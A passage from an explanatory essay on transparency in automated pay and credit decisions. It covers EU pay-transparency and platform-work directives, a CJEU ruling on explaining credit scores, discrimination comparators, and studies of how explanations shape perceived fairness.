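| Women | €600 (Ruth), €620, €640, €700 | €640 |
| Men | €600, €600, €620, €740 (Daniel) | €640 |

Ruth learns that women and men earn the same on average and that she earns €40 less than both averages. She doesn't learn that Daniel gets €740, or why. These averages can only show a gap between the sexes, so they won't reveal whether the program underpays her because it ignores the hours she spends training people.

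The directive also sets rules on which inputs count and whom a worker can compare herself with, both of which Adams left to each person. The value of Ruth's job depends on skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, plus other factors where they are relevant, whatever she thinks should count. In a legal claim, she can compare herself with a man who held a similar job before her, or with one at another company if a "single source" sets the pay for both. The single-source rule resembles the shared-allocator explanation of whom people choose as a referent.

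### Rules for drivers and couriers

The Pay Transparency Directive covers only people with an employment contract or relationship, which many drivers don't have. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through platforms such as Uber. Platforms must tell them the main parameters their automated systems use, the importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects decisions. Workers can also ask for an explanation and review of a particular decision, except for some self-employed people whom EU law classes as business users. A driver might therefore learn that her acceptance rate affects which trips she gets, but not which trips other drivers got.

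Most information about other workers goes to authorities and workers' representatives, who can request the average income and hours of people who regularly work through the platform. An average income would not help a driver find out why she was offered 12 cents less than the driver beside her. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally, and individual workers can ask for information on this evaluation.

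Workers' right to have their own data, including their ratings, sent directly to a third party may be more useful to her. A union could use it to pool the records of hundreds of drivers, which took the Oxford researchers two years under older data protection rights. The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another, so drivers could compare offers without meeting in person.

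So far, most people in the EU cannot use these rights. A directive requires member states to pass laws, and workers generally can't rely on it against a private company until their country has done so. The deadline for the pay transparency directive was 7 June 2026, according to the European Parliament. According to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully complied by 18 September, and six countries, including Germany and Austria, had not published a draft.

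Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the platform work law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds Lithuania. Only Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia appear on both lists.

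In the United States, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced in Congress in July 2025, would ban companies from using surveillance data to set individual workers' wages. Drivers might not need to compare their pay under a ban, but somebody would still have to compare offers to find out whether a company was breaking it. A more modest Colorado law from 2024 requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers what the passenger paid. Drivers can then compare their share with the company's, as many in the Oxford study wanted to do.

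### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The leading case on what this phrase means began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk, but the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

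A court in Vienna asked an expert what a woman would need to understand her score. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked what should happen if such a check required other people's personal data.

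In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the woman who had been scored was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court added that, for this sort of scoring, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed her result. It left that decision to the Vienna court, and in its press release it said only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

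The Court left open whether she could see the list of scores. If a company thinks the information contains other people's data or trade secrets, it must show that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

When someone learns how different data would have changed her result, she can compare herself with a hypothetical version of herself. Suppose a bank refuses Ruth a loan because she earns €1,800 a month, and truthfully tells her that €2,000 would have been enough. Daniel also earns €1,800, but he got the loan because the bank asks for only €1,700 in his district. Ruth now knows how to qualify, which is useful, but she doesn't know that the bank requires a higher income in her district than in Daniel's.

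If the bank had changed her address in the calculation but not her income, the explanation would have revealed the difference. People can therefore compare themselves with a hypothetical version of themselves instead of a real referent, if somebody changes the right piece of data. The bank usually chooses which piece to change, and it has little reason to choose the one that would embarrass it most.

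### Why discrimination claims need a comparator

Someone who claims discrimination usually has to point to a comparator, a person or group in a similar situation who was treated better. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that under EU law a claimant must show that a rule or decision does harm, that the harm falls significantly on a legally protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with how others in a similar situation fare. If she succeeds, the other side has to justify the rule or refute the claim.

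A judge decides whether Ruth's choice of comparator is legitimate. European judges have considered, for example, whether clinical therapists and pharmacists do equal work, and whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time ones.

Wachter and colleagues argue that automated decisions deprive people of the chance to compare their treatment with that of others. Seeing colleagues get promoted or comparing supermarket prices helps people tell whether they are being treated fairly. A customer often can't make such comparisons online, for example with targeted adverts, so she may never suspect discrimination. If she does, she may not know what rule the company used or who it applied to, so she can't tell who is in a comparable position.

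They contrast this with a German case about Lufthansa, which hired only pilots taller than 1.65 metres. Once people know of such a rule, they can use height statistics to show that it excludes more women than men, which they cannot do with a rule they have never seen.

The argument is persuasive, but it may exaggerate how well people could compare themselves with others before. Even employees of the Southeast Asian bank misjudged what their peers earned. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, given the right legal safeguards. An investigator can rerun a program after changing a person's sex or address, but can't rerun a manager's decision. Both arguments can be right, because algorithms make comparison easier for anyone with access to the program and harder for everyone else.

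The law already makes some allowance for missing comparators. In an equal pay claim, a woman who cannot find a real comparator can use statistics, or evidence of how the employer would have treated a man in her position. Under the Pay Transparency Directive, an employer who ignores its disclosure duties normally has to prove that it did not discriminate, so secrecy is a legal risk for the employer.

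Wachter and colleagues also propose that companies and courts use a standard statistic, "conditional demographic disparity". It checks whether a protected group makes up a larger share of the people who lose out than of the people who benefit, and then repeats the check among people in similar situations. Suppose 200 packers are eligible for a bonus:

| | Women with bonus | Women without | Men with bonus | Men without |
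|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles with light boxes | 15 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Aisles with heavy boxes | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 65 | 35 |

Women are 65% of the packers without a bonus and only 35% of those with one. This disparity disappears among packers who handle the same boxes. Women are 20% of both groups in the light aisles and 80% of both in the heavy aisles.

Whether that clears the company depends on how packers end up in the heavy aisles. If they choose their aisles freely, comparing people in the same aisle may be reasonable. If the program sends women there, the comparison hides the decision the women should be complaining about. Wachter and colleagues accept that a statistic cannot settle this and want the final decision to stay with judges. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) similarly warns that computer scientists and courts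 often leave such value judgements unstated.

### Do explanations make a decision seem fairer?

Reuben Binns, who later worked on the study of Uber drivers' records, and colleagues tested several ways of explaining automated decisions in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). Participants read about imaginary decisions on matters such as loans, insurance and promotions, with one of four kinds of explanation:

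- how much each piece of information had counted
- what change in the information would have changed the result
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people in the same categories

When each person saw only one kind of explanation, which kind they saw made little difference to how just the decision seemed, and the type of decision mattered much more. Differences appeared when the same people saw several kinds, and decisions explained by a similar past case tended to seem least just.

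The past case was not a referent in Adams's sense, so this doesn't necessarily mean that comparison with a real person is unhelpful. For an insurance premium, the explanation might describe an earlier customer with a similar record who later had an accident. The applicant can learn from this why the company expects her to be expensive, but not whether it charged similar customers the same. She may also find it unfair to pay more because of a stranger's accident.

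In *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge and colleagues adapted the four styles and asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Explanations based on similar cases again seemed less fair. Explanations that showed how changing the defendant's race would have altered the prediction helped people notice unfair treatment in individual cases, so a lower fairness rating could mean that the explanation had worked.

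In newer experiments, too, people liked to be told more, at least up to a point. Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski found in *'There Is Not Enough Information'* (2022) that the amount of information people got about an automated loan decision affected whether they felt adequately informed, and those who did tended to trust the system more. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and found that explanations made them feel better informed. A chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no clear effect. But someone can feel well informed about a decision and still resent it, and nobody in these experiments was refused a real loan.

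In an earlier study, René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), students in an online course had more at stake because they were judging their own grades. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they had an explanation of how it worked. The explanation no longer helped when they also saw the detailed scores behind the grade, perhaps because the scores gave them more to disagree with.

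*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to Ruth's problem. Groups of people used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves, and then saw what each member had asked for and received. Seeing this made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. When the group could then adjust the division together, perceived fairness rose much more consistently. Adams's theory would predict the mixed reactions, since some people who look at others' inputs and outcomes will find a mismatch and others will be reassured. Similarly, comparisons in the pay studies did the most harm when workers could not see a reason for the difference.

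Explanations can also change people's opinions without making them more accurate. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl asked people to work out occupations from short biographies, with help from an AI system. Explanations that highlighted words associated with gender made the system seem less fair, and people overrode it more often. But the explanations did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes. A company could therefore choose explanations that make its system look fair, whether or not it is.

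### Should other people's scores stay private?

The most obvious objection to showing Ruth how others were scored is that Daniel has a right to privacy. A credit score can reveal that he is in debt, and a packing score that he had a bad month. Even averages can give people away. If there are only two women in Ruth's category, and she earns €600 while their average is €640, the other woman earns

(2 × €640) − €600 = €680

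In such cases, the Pay Transparency Directive allows countries to give the figures only to workers' representatives, labour inspectors or equality bodies, which can then advise Ruth on whether she has a claim. This protects her colleague's privacy, but Ruth may be unable to see the comparison in a small team, where it would probably matter most to her.

The company could get around this by publishing the scores its program would give to a range of imaginary packers, including two who differ only in how much time they spend training others. Ruth could then see that training earns no points, without anyone losing privacy. But she would have to trust that the program scores real packers the same way, so someone independent would need to check.

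Norway's tax authority publishes people's incomes, but since 2014 the country has tried to discourage searches by letting people find out who looked them up. Searches fell sharply after the change. It probably put off nosy neighbours, but it may also have deterred people with a good reason to compare, such as an employee who suspects that her boss underpays women.

Companies also worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. In the bonus program, Ruth's 576 parcels earn her 72 points before deductions for errors, or 1.8 points for each hour of a 40-hour week. If she spends five hours a week training newcomers, she loses 9 points. Once everyone knows this, the company may struggle to find anyone willing to do the training.

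That is a drawback, but the formula is at fault, and packers may eventually notice the flaw anyway. Disclosure is less of a problem when the easiest way to raise a score is to do what it is supposed to measure. If borrowers learn that paying on time improves their credit score and start to pay on time, lenders have little reason to object. Designers can also prepare for gaming. In a large field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight showed that decision rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake outperformed standard ones.

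Keeping the formula secret while showing people one another's results might seem a sensible compromise, but a few results can be enough to reveal the formula. Suppose Ruth and Daniel know that the score depends only on parcels and errors, with a fixed number of points for each parcel (p) and a fixed deduction for each error (e). Ruth scored 71 with 576 parcels and 2 errors, and Daniel scored 72 with 608 parcels and 8 errors:

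576p − 2e = 71

608p − 8e = 72

The only solution is p = 0.125 and e = 0.5, or one point for every eight parcels and half a point off for each error. Real systems use far more data and are much harder to reconstruct, but a company with a valuable formula still has some reason to worry about releasing many results. A workers' representative with everyone's records could use the same calculation to check whether the program treats all the packers alike, without telling Ruth what Daniel scored.
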